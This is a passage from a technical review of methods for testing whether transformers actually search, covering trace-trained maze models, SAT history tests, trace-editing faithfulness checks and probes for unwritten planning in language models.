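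Stechly and colleagues suggest that the match on Wilson mazes may be an artefact of the training data rather than a sign that the model adapts its effort to the problem. The correlation of 0.02 is weaker support than it seems, because the Wilson model solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes and there is no reason to expect a failed search to have the right length. A better test would use unfamiliar mazes that the model can often solve. The Searchformer-style model, for example, solved 62.1% of the drunkard's-walk mazes, but the published correlations for that model pool all five kinds of maze.

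The Wilson model's results on grids without walls are stronger evidence against the idea that trace length shows effort. It solved only 5 of 100 such grids and often wrote until it hit the token limit. Short searches alone don't cause this, since a model trained on Wilson mazes with A* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens still solved 72.8% of Wilson mazes with shorter traces. The problem seems to be the unfamiliar layout, so a long trace can mean that the model can't handle the grid.

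The correlation of 0.98 isn't good evidence of search either. It shows that the trace depends on the maze, but a reciting model, which computes its answer before writing the trace, would produce the same lengths. A model could also produce some of the correlation by writing longer traces when the start and goal are far apart. Comparing mazes with equal distances between start and goal would control for that.

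Trace length may still help distinguish correct-trace models from swapped-trace models on familiar mazes. Training on swapped traces pairs each maze with a trace of unrelated length, so the correlation should be near zero for these models. But they still solve most familiar mazes, so a missing correlation wouldn't show that a model can't find routes.

### The same decision in the same state

A* chooses its next position from the search state alone, so a model that follows A* should make the same choice whenever the state is the same. Phua and colleagues tested this property with another search algorithm on the 3-SAT problem.

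A 3-SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions called *clauses*. Each clause offers three ways to satisfy it, and the solver must find values that satisfy every clause. Take these two:

- a is false, or b is false, or c is true.
- a is false, or b is false, or c is false.

If the solver makes a and b true, the first clause forces c to be true, which breaks the second, so the solver has to go back and change a or b. Working out forced values, such as c's, is called *constraint propagation*.

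In these experiments, external software propagated the constraints, wrote the resulting state into the text, and returned to an earlier decision when the model signalled a backtrack. The model also chose which variable to set and its value. It only had to recognise contradictions that the software had already exposed. The main problems had 50 variables and 200 clauses, and the models had about 6 million parameters.

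#### Changing the history

For the *history-transplant test*, Phua and colleagues found pairs of moments with the same current state but different earlier decisions. For example, one run might set a to true and then b to false, while another makes the same assignments in the opposite order. They then checked whether the model's most likely next action was the same in both cases.

An ordinary transformer trained on complete traces chose the same action in 71.4% of 28,420 pairs. On a graph-colouring task, where connected nodes must have different colours, it did so in 89.1% of 458 pairs.

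The researchers compared it with a model that uses *Selective State Attention* (SSA). In an ordinary language model, each token can attend to everything before it. SSA masks out previous decisions, so the tokens of a decision can attend only to the problem and to earlier tokens of the same decision. The position numbers restart at each decision, so they don't reveal how long the search has run.

The SSA model chose the same action in every pair, as it must, because its design prevents it from reading the history. An SSA model with random weights would also pass, so passing can't be evidence of search.

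Failing the test is also hard to interpret, because several variables may be equally good choices and the history may only affect how the model breaks the tie. The decision to backtrack provides a cleaner test, since a contradiction is either present or not. On 1,314 stored states, Phua and colleagues measured how well each model's probability of backtracking separated states with a contradiction from those without. The ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.944 with the history and 0.772 without it. The SSA model scored 0.904 in both cases, so the ordinary model was slightly better when it had the history.

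#### Deleting the history

In *state-rebuilt inference*, the software deletes all earlier decisions before each step, leaving the model with only the problem and the current state. The table shows how many problems the models solved.

| Model | Training data | Solved with history | Solved without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 5,000 complete traces | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| SSA transformer | 5,000 complete traces | 28.9% | 93.4% |
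| Ordinary transformer | 100,000 single states | not tested | 93.0% |

The SSA model scored low with history present, even though it can't read that history. Phua and colleagues attribute this to long texts, which can put tokens at positions the model never saw in training. The token budget may also have lowered the score, because 70.3% of the attempts timed out. On graph colouring, increasing the budget from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens raised the SSA model's score from 69.5% to 97%, while the ordinary model stayed at 68.5%.

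The ordinary model's drop to 4.8% could mean that it never learned to search, or that it learned a search procedure that wrongly depends on the history. Its low score with the history present favours the first explanation. So does an experiment in which a perfect detector identified dead ends for the models. The SSA model then solved every problem, but the ordinary model solved only 46.3% on average, with huge differences between training runs, so its choice of variables and values must also have been poor.

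But the ordinary model was good at ranking states by whether they contained a contradiction, and it kept some of this ability without the history. The third row of the table shows that the architecture can learn the task from single states. Deleting the history also gives the model a kind of text it hasn't seen, because in training only the first decision came directly after the problem, before the solver had set any variables. A model that had learned a workable but history-dependent procedure would probably fail on such text. On balance, a badly implemented procedure seems more likely than no procedure.

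The SSA model's 93.4% doesn't show that the model itself compares alternatives either. A program using the same software solved every problem of this size by choosing variables and values at random and backtracking at each contradiction. The model and the software together perform a search, but the model may only have learned to associate each state with an action.

A model can even be consistent because it ignores the state. Phua and colleagues trained another ordinary transformer with a penalty for any effect of the history on its decisions. Its backtracking scores were almost the same with and without the history, but it never rated backtracking as the more likely choice when there was a contradiction.

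Failing a transplant test is therefore evidence that a model departs from a rule based only on the state, but passing provides little evidence about whether it searches. The researcher must also define the state correctly. Some SAT solvers favour variables that appeared in recent contradictions, so they can correctly make different choices after different histories. Their search state has to include the record of those contradictions.

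Researchers could run a similar test on models trained on randomised A*. When A* expands a position, it can add the neighbours to the open list in any order. Researchers could swap the `create` entries for two neighbours and check whether the model still closes the same position next. The test should use steps where one open position has a clearly lower f than the rest, so that tie-breaking doesn't matter.

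### Answers that change when the trace is edited

If a model takes its answer from its trace, changing the trace should change the answer. A good edit has one correct consequence that a program can work out in advance. Simply damaging the trace is a poor test, because an unexpected token could also change the answer of a model that doesn't use the trace's meaning.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) uses edits of this kind on problems whose steps form a known chain of dependencies, such as a series of sums. After an edit, a program recalculates everything that depends on it, and the model passes if it gives the recalculated answer. Pan and Pan also make *placebo edits*, which change the text but not its meaning, to measure how often a change in the text alone changes the answer.

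In the earlier 3-by-3 maze example, A* broke a tie between (0,0) and (1,1) by writing `close 0 0 c2 c1`, and then found the goal. A researcher can change only this entry in the finished trace, to `close 1 1 c2 c1`, and ask the model for the plan. The edited trace is still a valid A* trace, but it reaches the goal from (1,1), so the plan should go through (1,1). For a placebo edit, the researcher can instead swap the order of the `create` entries for (0,0) and (1,1), which should leave the plan unchanged.

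A model trained on randomised A* is best for this test, because its training traces include ties broken both ways. If it switches to (1,1) after the first edit and stays with (0,0) after the second, its plan depends on what the trace records. If it stays with (0,0) both times, its plan probably doesn't come from the trace. Any other plan suggests that the edit only disrupted the model. A swapped-trace model can be used to check the method, since its plans shouldn't follow the edits.

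Editing a trace partway through can test whether the search itself responds. On the map of six towns, after expanding A, A* has C, D and B on its open list, with f values of 4, 5 and 7. If a researcher changes D's recorded cost so far from 3 to 7, its f rises to 9. A* continuing from this record would close C and then B, and return S–B–G instead of S–A–D–G. Changing the cost from 3 to 4 is a good control, because D's f rises only to 6 and A* still takes it before B.

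However, these edits contradict the map, where the route to D has length 3. A model that used the map to correct the trace would keep its original route, even though it had read the trace. Edits that leave the trace valid avoid this ambiguity.

#### The bias from keeping only correct answers

Researchers sometimes run such tests only on problems that the model originally answered correctly. Pan and Pan show that this restriction can change the result. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and within each group, whether it answers correctly is unrelated to whether it follows the edit.

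| Problems | Number | Correct originally | Follow the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 |
| Hard | 100 | 30 | 40 | 12 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 120 | 84 |

The model follows the edit on 60% of all problems, but on 70% of those it answered correctly (84 of 120). Keeping only correct answers removes most of the hard problems, where the model follows edits less often.

To get the general formula, let C be 1 when the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 when the model follows the edit and 0 otherwise. The rate among correct answers is E[AC]/E[C], and the rate among all answers is E[A]. Subtracting gives

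gap = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1).

In the example, the covariance is 0.42 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.06. Dividing it by 0.6 gives the gap of 10 percentage points. The formula is an identity, so it holds regardless of why the two are related.

Difficulty is one possible reason. Another is that a model may get the right answer either by using its trace or by a shortcut. Answers it reaches without either are likely to be wrong, so removing wrong answers raises the apparent share that depend on the trace.

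Pan and Pan tested four deployed language models on arithmetic problems and found a positive gap in all four. For GLM-5.3, the gap was 7.4 points on 1,000 problems. The number of editable operations, their measure of difficulty, accounted for 42.8% of this gap. In these runs, they detected no shortcuts, so the second explanation remains a prediction.

The bias could go the other way in trace-trained models. If a model solves easy mazes directly and relies on its trace only for hard ones, its correct answers will follow edits to the trace less often than its answers overall. The covariance would then be negative, and keeping only correct answers would make the model seem less dependent on its trace than it is.

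The same kind of selection affects trace validity. On familiar mazes, Stechly and colleagues' Searchformer-style model wrote valid traces for 81.1% of its correct answers. The figure for all its answers on those mazes is only about 47%, assuming that nearly every valid trace led to a correct plan, as was the case across all their test mazes.

Pan and Pan recommend testing all answers whenever a program can calculate the correct response to an edit. For a maze, this isn't always possible with the model's own traces, because an illegal step may leave A* with no correct way to continue. Dropping those traces would introduce another selection effect. A researcher could avoid this by giving the model a correct trace from the solver, editing that trace, and including every maze. This would test how the model uses a valid trace, though the model might not have written that trace.

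Editing the trace gives the most direct behavioural evidence on premise 3, that the answer depends on the search. But if the model passes this test on a finished trace, that shows only that it can read a plan from the trace. To test whether the model also chooses the next step as A* would, the researcher has to edit an unfinished trace or examine the model's choices one by one.

### Choices that match a strategy's next step

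Two strategies can perform equally well while choosing different steps. Comparing a model's next-step probabilities with those of a known strategy should therefore be a stricter test than comparing their results.

In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on transformers trained from scratch to imitate several strategies. The models explored trees that they couldn't see in advance. At each step, a model chose an unvisited node, and the environment revealed the node's children and a noisy estimate of the reward below it. In the main tree experiment, each node had two children, the tree was six levels deep, and the model had 50 steps to find the best of eight rewards.

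The strategies fall into two families. *Leaf sampling* chooses from all unvisited nodes, either at random or by taking one whose parent had the highest estimate. *Path sampling* restarts from the root at every step and chooses a branch at each level until it reaches an unvisited node. It can choose branches at random, by their estimated reward, or by UCT, a rule that adds a bonus for rarely tried branches.

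Suppose the root has two children, X and Y. The search has visited X and found its children X1 and X2, but hasn't visited Y.

| Next node | Random leaf sampling | Random path sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| X1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| X2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Kim and colleagues measured such differences with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If p(x) is the probability that the reference strategy chooses node x and q(x) is the model's probability, the divergence is

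Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)).

The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical. In this example, if the reference is random path sampling and the model actually does random leaf sampling, the divergence is about 0.059 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two strategies in the formula changes it to about 0.057, which is the average amount by which one of the model's decisions shifts the log odds towards random leaf sampling. Starting from even odds, reaching 20 to 1 would take about 53 decisions like this one, so a researcher needs many to tell such similar strategies apart.

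The trained models closely matched their reference strategies on six measures of performance, including how often and how quickly they found the best reward. The models trained on leaf sampling also had low KL divergence from their references, but those trained on path sampling had much higher divergence. Kim and colleagues conclude that these models probably don't fully reproduce the strategies they learned from.

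The paper gives two reasons why the model trained on path sampling diverged more from the algorithm it imitated. The first is that the training traces record which node path sampling chose but not the branches it took to get there, so the model has to work out the whole descent in one step. This seems a good explanation, because in the paper's theoretical construction for path sampling, a transformer writes out the path before it chooses a node. The second is that path sampling is random and the order of some visits hardly affects the result. Randomness alone can't explain the divergence, because random leaf sampling is also random and its imitator had low divergence. But if the order rarely matters, that would explain how the models could perform well while making different choices.

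The measurement method may also have raised the scores. Kim and colleagues estimated the reference probabilities by running each strategy 100 times from the same point. With 21 equally likely nodes, sampling error would give even a perfect copy an average divergence of about 0.1. Researchers should therefore score a second set of runs from each strategy in the same way to find out what a perfect copy would get.

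A low divergence isn't always evidence of search. In these experiments, the text listed every unvisited node with a number at each step, and the model answered with a number. To imitate random leaf sampling, it only had to pick a number from the list at random. Matching the strategy that favours high estimates is better evidence, because the model has to connect each node with its parent's estimate and respond to differences between the estimates. The model still doesn't have to remember which nodes are unvisited, because the text lists them.

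For A* models, the test should again focus on steps where rival algorithms would choose differently, and should measure how far the model diverges from each rival as well as from A*. The same precautions would apply when researchers extract search trees from a language model's reasoning without knowing its true strategy.

### Which signs separate search from imitation

The table assumes that the researcher uses the controls described above.

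| Sign | Separates a rule-following search from an imitation of its style? | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Longer traces on harder problems | Partly, on familiar problems: a swapped-trace model's lengths shouldn't follow the maze | A reciting model would pass, and a lost model can write very long traces |
| Same decision in the same state | No: a pass can come from the attention mask or from always making the same choice | A model with a flawed, history-dependent search would fail |
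| Plan follows an edit to the trace | Yes, for whether the answer depends on the trace, if placebo edits leave the plan unchanged | A model may correct an edit that contradicts the problem, and keeping only correct answers can bias the result |
| Next-step probabilities match the strategy | Yes, for whether the model makes the strategy's choices, if the test includes steps where rival strategies differ | The answer may not depend on those choices, and some strategies are easy to match without evaluating anything |

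## Whether results carry over to ordinary models

Suppose a detector passes every test on trace-trained models: it finds the open list, still gives correct results when traces are swapped, and predicts what happens when someone edits a trace. Researchers would also want to use it on general-purpose language models not trained on A*, and Premise 4 is that it will work there too. Testing on more maze models can't establish this, because ordinary models differ from them in several ways that could make a detector fail.

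### Differences that could break a detector

| Difference | Trace-trained maze models | Ordinary language models | Detectors most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | A few hundred symbols in a fixed format | Many ways to word the same step | Trace checkers, trace edits and probes |
| Tasks | One | Many | Probes and circuit analysis |
| Earlier training | Usually none | Huge amounts of text | Behavioural tests |
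| Size | Tens or hundreds of millions of parameters | Usually billions or more | Circuit analysis |
| Where search could happen | Mainly in the written trace | In the text, in the activations, in both or nowhere | All of them |

In a maze trace, `close 1 1` has one meaning and a program can parse it. An ordinary model might write "the other corridor looked better", and a person or a second model has to decide which step that describes, so any mistakes they make end up in the labels. Probing raises a related problem, because a description of one position may span several tokens and the researcher has to choose which token's activations to read.

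A model that performs many tasks can use the same parts for different purposes. A probe that separates open from closed positions in a maze model might respond to any list of unfinished items in an ordinary model. Disabling an attention head may also damage several abilities, which makes its role in search harder to isolate.

Search may also be much rarer in ordinary use than in a test set, which would make a detector's positive results less reliable. For example, a detector might miss 5% of searches and wrongly flag 5% of other responses. If half the test cases involve search, 95% of the cases it flags are real searches, but if only one response in 50 involves search, about 28% are.

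Pretraining mainly affects behavioural tests. A pretrained model may have seen many similar problems, so it can answer an altered problem correctly without comparing options. Size mainly affects circuit analysis, since a larger model has more heads that could share a function and more combinations of heads to disable.

### Why written search is a weak test for internal search

The most serious difference is where the search happens. Trace-trained models mainly provide known cases of search written out in the model's output, but much of the interest in detectors is in using them on models that compare plans in their activations and write down only the result.

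In written A*, the candidates and their costs are in the text, and the researcher knows that the model must choose between them just after `close`. A model that searches internally has to hold the candidates and their values in its activations, without any text to show where they are. It may also represent them in an unfamiliar format, such as the merged sets of reachable nodes in some answer-only models. A detector can therefore succeed on written search by relying on features that internal search lacks.

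A detector of written search might respond when a model compares candidates for the problem in the prompt, or it might respond to any text that looks like a record of a search. If both kinds give a positive result on 95% of correct-trace models, a positive result there doesn't help a researcher tell which kind they have. If the first kind gives a false alarm on 5% of swapped-trace models and the second on 90%, one false alarm multiplies the odds that the researcher has the second kind by 18. That is a good reason to distrust the detector on ordinary models, whose text often sounds like deliberation.

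If a probe can't detect the comparison made when A* returns to an older position, even with exact labels and a known place to look, there is little reason to trust it in harder cases where neither is available. A detector of internal search, however, should find none in a model that searches step by step in its text, so a negative result there doesn't count against it.

Detectors of internal search need their own test cases. Gradually removing the written steps, as Deng and colleagues did for multiplication, might produce some, but researchers wouldn't know what the finished model computes. Researchers can be certain of the labels for networks with hand-built weights, but these networks are much tidier than trained ones.

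### A pretrained model that writes A* traces

The Qwen3-8B models that Stechly and colleagues fine-tuned fall between the small maze models and ordinary language models. They have the usual pretraining and write their traces in English, but the sentences follow a fixed template and the task is still to solve mazes.

Stechly and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. A researcher could therefore give the model an A* trace and run the same probe with the additions switched on and off. The original model solved only 1.3% of Wilson mazes, so if the probe did equally well on both versions, it would probably be detecting something that any capable language model extracts from such text.

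Premise 3, that the answer depends on the search, may not hold for Wilson mazes. The answer-only version solved almost all of them, so the correct-trace version could be writing out a search while finding the route some other way. Mazes made by depth-first carving are a better test. The correct-trace version did much better on them than the answer-only version, so its answers there may depend partly on the trace.

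But neither kind of maze has loops, so each maze has only one route to the goal. A researcher therefore can't edit the trace so that it leads legally to a different route and then check whether the plan follows. That test needs mazes with loops, where the correct-trace version rarely follows A*. It solved 6.0% of Searchformer-style mazes, and only 6.6% of those solutions came with valid traces. A new version fine-tuned on mazes with loops, using randomised A*, would be a better test case.

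Stechly and colleagues scored only the models' outputs, so they didn't test how well an internal detector transfers. The next step is to apply a detector developed on the small models to the fine-tuned ones without adjusting it. If it fails on valid traces of the same algorithm, the change in language, pretraining or size is probably responsible. If it succeeds, it works despite those changes, but this is shown only for written search on one task.

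### Search trees in ordinary reasoning text

Some researchers have already applied detectors to ordinary models. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language models playing four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers held a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 whose full reasoning was available.

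GPT-5 read each trace and turned it into a tree of the moves considered, with the model's possible first moves at the top level, the opponent's replies at the next, and so on. As a check, a person extracted the trees from 140 other traces by hand. GPT-5 produced exactly the same tree for 75% of them, and half of the mismatches differed by no more than about one move. It found 97% of the first moves but only 84% of the moves four levels down. The trees provide ground truth for the moves written in the trace, though not for how the model chose its move.

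#### Two rules for choosing a move

Chen and colleagues then compared rules that might explain the choices. All the rules use a formula h that scores a board by features such as three in a row. The *myopic* rule scores only the board right after each first move. The *full look-ahead* rule scores the boards at the ends of the written lines and works backwards, assuming each player picks the best option.

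Suppose the model considers moves A and B, and the trace names two replies to each.

| First move | Score right after it | Scores after the two replies | Value with full look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 and 6 | 2 |

The myopic rule favours A. Full look-ahead favours B, because the opponent would answer A with the reply that leaves a score of 1. Each rule assigns a move a probability proportional to e raised to the move's value, so the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88% and full look-ahead gives it 27%. Over many turns, a researcher can see which rule better predicts the actual moves.

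A third rule mixes the two. For a board s where the opponent moves next, its value is

V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·min V(s′),

where s′ ranges over the boards after the replies named in the trace. Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic rule, and 1 gives full look-ahead. In the example, the preferred move changes from A to B when γ passes 2/3.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than full look-ahead for all 13 models that had enough data. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the move correctly, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and full look-ahead 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lines of play but don't act on them.

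#### Checking the method on simulated choices

The fitting procedure might favour the myopic rule even when the moves came from full look-ahead, so Chen and colleagues ran a *model-recovery* check. They kept each model's extracted trees but replaced its real moves with moves sampled from the full look-ahead rule, then fitted both rules to these simulated moves. They repeated the procedure with moves sampled from the myopic rule. For 12 of the 13 models, the rule that had generated the moves fitted better both times. The exception had the least data, with 211 turns.

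Detectors need this kind of test, because the researchers knew the correct answer in advance. But it covers only the last part of the method. The simulated moves came from the same trees and used the same type of scoring formula as the fits, so the test wouldn't reveal errors in the trees or the formula.

The results depend somewhat on the scoring formula. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a more general one, the myopic rule still fitted better for all 13 models, but γ rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for three of them. The formula can also hide look-ahead. The opponent plays next after a model's move, so a heavy penalty for the opponent's three in a row has the same effect as checking whether the opponent could win immediately.

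The trees may also put full look-ahead at a disadvantage. In the 140 hand-checked traces, the person found 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so most first moves had no reply. When a trace names a reply, full look-ahead scores a board with an extra opposing piece on it, which will often lower the score. A move with no named reply avoids this penalty. If the models look furthest ahead on the moves they are inclined to play, full look-ahead will tend to predict that they avoid those moves. The recovery check can't detect this problem because the simulated players use the same flawed scores.

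#### Cutting paragraphs from the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of the text directly, by removing paragraphs from three models' reasoning and asking for a new move. They always removed the final decision so that the model couldn't copy it.

| What else they removed | How often the move changed in each model |
|---|---|
| The longest discussion of a move the model didn't choose | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
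| The whole discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same discussion, except paragraphs that name only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

The second row is good evidence that the text affects the choice. The third row is weaker evidence that deep lines don't matter, because the paragraphs left in place can include conclusions drawn from those lines. A sentence such as "this move looks strong" mentions no later moves, so it would stay even if it were based on a search four moves ahead. A model that used its deep search and wrote down the result might therefore be mistaken for a myopic one.

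#### A known look-ahead rule as a test

Researchers could use trace-trained models to check the entire method. They could write a program that searches four-in-a-row positions, exploring some moves much further than others, and describes its search in varied English. They would then train two models on the same traces, except that the final move would be chosen by full look-ahead for one model and by the myopic rule for the other.

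Before using the models as test cases, the researcher should confirm that each one learned its rule. On new positions where the rules give different moves, each model should usually make its own rule's move. Replacing a harmless reply in the trace with a winning one should change the first model's move but not the second's.

Researchers could then check the trees GPT-5 extracted against the program's log. The fits should give a γ near 1 for the first model and near 0 for the second, and removing the deep lines should affect only the first. Running the test with and without sentences that state a verdict would show whether those sentences hide the use of look-ahead. If the method classified both models as myopic, its conclusion about ordinary models would need to be re-examined.

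### Looking for plans in the activations

The four-in-a-row method can find only what a model writes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for unwritten planning in the open models Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They gave each model the first line of a rhyming couplet and examined its activations at the line break, before it began the second line. If the first line ended in "fright", for example, the second might end in "night".

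In the larger models, linear probes at the line break could often predict the coming rhyme word. Ma and Rui used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a line ending in a different word, such as "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with that word. At the best layer of Gemma-3-27B, it did so 63% of the time (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The effect was close to zero in the other 13 models, which still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. A researcher who used only probes would have reported a plan at the line break in several models that don't use one there.

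Even in Gemma-3-27B, the result isn't evidence of search. Patching changed which sound the model rhymed with, and the first line had already fixed that sound. The model may have copied the sound to the line break and chosen the word much later. The experiment didn't test whether the model considered several words and compared them. Ma and Rui also had no model known to plan its rhymes in advance, so they couldn't measure how often their method would miss such a model.

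Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, came closer to testing for candidates, although they used small models they had trained themselves. In one task, the models had to find a path between two nodes in a graph with two correct routes and at least one dead-end decoy, and they wrote only the path. The researchers compressed all the activations from reading the graph into one of 256 codes. They then measured the *mutual information* between this code and each route, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

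One analysis took problems the model had solved and compared the correct route it hadn't used with the decoy. In models trained in the standard way, the code carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused route as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on longer paths. The models therefore seem to represent more than the route they are about to write. But tracing back from the goal would reach both correct routes and never the decoy, so the result doesn't show that the models compared the two routes.

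Ustaomeroglu and colleagues checked their measurement on data where the mutual information was known. They created pairs of labels, A and B, each with 1,024 possible values, where B matched A with a chosen probability. The mutual information is 10 bits when that probability is 1 and about 4 bits when it is 0.5. They then assigned real activations to each label, and their method ranked the cases correctly. As with the simulated four-in-a-row choices, this test validates the measurement but doesn't show that a high value means planning.

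Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested models on continuing sequences generated by an artificial grammar. Probe results on this task were inconclusive, clearly beating chance only for the next token. They see this as a weakness of probing, but their own measure also fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens, so the models may have held little information about later tokens. Testing the probes on a model known to plan further ahead on the same task would help settle whether they were missing something.

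The Llama-3.1 case study by Eberle and colleagues has a similar gap. It illustrates AlgEval, their proposed programme for finding which algorithms language models use by testing hypotheses about known algorithms against the model's internals. They compared the layers with breadth-first and depth-first search, and also measured attention in the 8-billion-parameter model. The final token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of 32 layers, and to rooms on the wrong path in three. They suggest that the model gradually directs its attention towards the goal without searching exhaustively.

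That would fit the attention pattern, but so would a model that had only learned which rooms matter. The activations also changed smoothly from layer to layer, with similarities above 0.95 after the first few layers, which makes it doubtful that each layer carries out a separate search step. One could test the comparison method on a hand-built transformer that performs one step of breadth-first search per layer. If the method couldn't detect the algorithm there, its failure to detect it in Llama would be very weak evidence that Llama doesn't use it.

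### A staged validation

Researchers could make a better case for premise 4 by introducing the differences between maze models and ordinary models in stages, so that if a detector failed, they would have a good idea why. They should set the detector's method and thresholds on an initial set of models and keep them unchanged through every later stage.

In the first stage, separate models would learn from A*, greedy, depth-first and breadth-first traces of the same mazes. All the traces would use the same format and include g and h, so that the detector couldn't recognise an algorithm by its notation. A program would first confirm that each model makes the choices it was taught. The detector would then have to identify each model's algorithm from steps where the algorithms make different choices.

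Each design also needs many training runs with different random seeds. To bring the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate below 5%, a detector must identify 59 independently trained models that search without missing any. Measuring false alarms to the same standard requires another 59 models that don't search. Training this many models takes a lot of compute if they are large, but is feasible if they are small.

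The next controls match the style of a search. Swapped-trace models are one kind, and an *answer-first model* would be another. It learns to write the plan and then a correct A* trace for the same maze. Its plan can't depend on the written trace, because the model writes the plan first. The researcher could show the detector only the trace and the corresponding activations, so that the detector can't use the order of the text to identify the model. The model might still search internally before it writes the plan, so it is a reliable negative only for detectors of written search.

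The third stage would fine-tune pretrained models on traces. It should use several base models, word each step in many ways, and mix in ordinary tasks so that the models don't only search. Some versions should then learn to omit more and more of the written steps. These would show when the detector stops working as search moves out of the text, or as the model stops searching.

Finally, one group should train a new set of models and keep the labels secret while another group runs the detector. The labels should come from checks on each model, such as whether its plans change to match edits to its traces, not just from its training recipe. Models whose mechanism remains uncertain should have no label and not count towards the score. Only a small minority of the models should search, because a detector that works on a balanced set may produce mostly false alarms on a realistic one. The second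 group should not know how small this minority is.

After that, researchers could reasonably try the detector on an ordinary model, where no label exists. Its verdicts should lead to predictions that could turn out wrong. Suppose its output indicates that a model playing four-in-a-row rejected a move because of one particular reply. The researcher can change the board so that the reply no longer works, while keeping the myopic scores of the candidate moves in the same order. If the model now plays the move, and the same thing happens across many positions, the detector's output has predicted behavior that the myopic rule can't explain.
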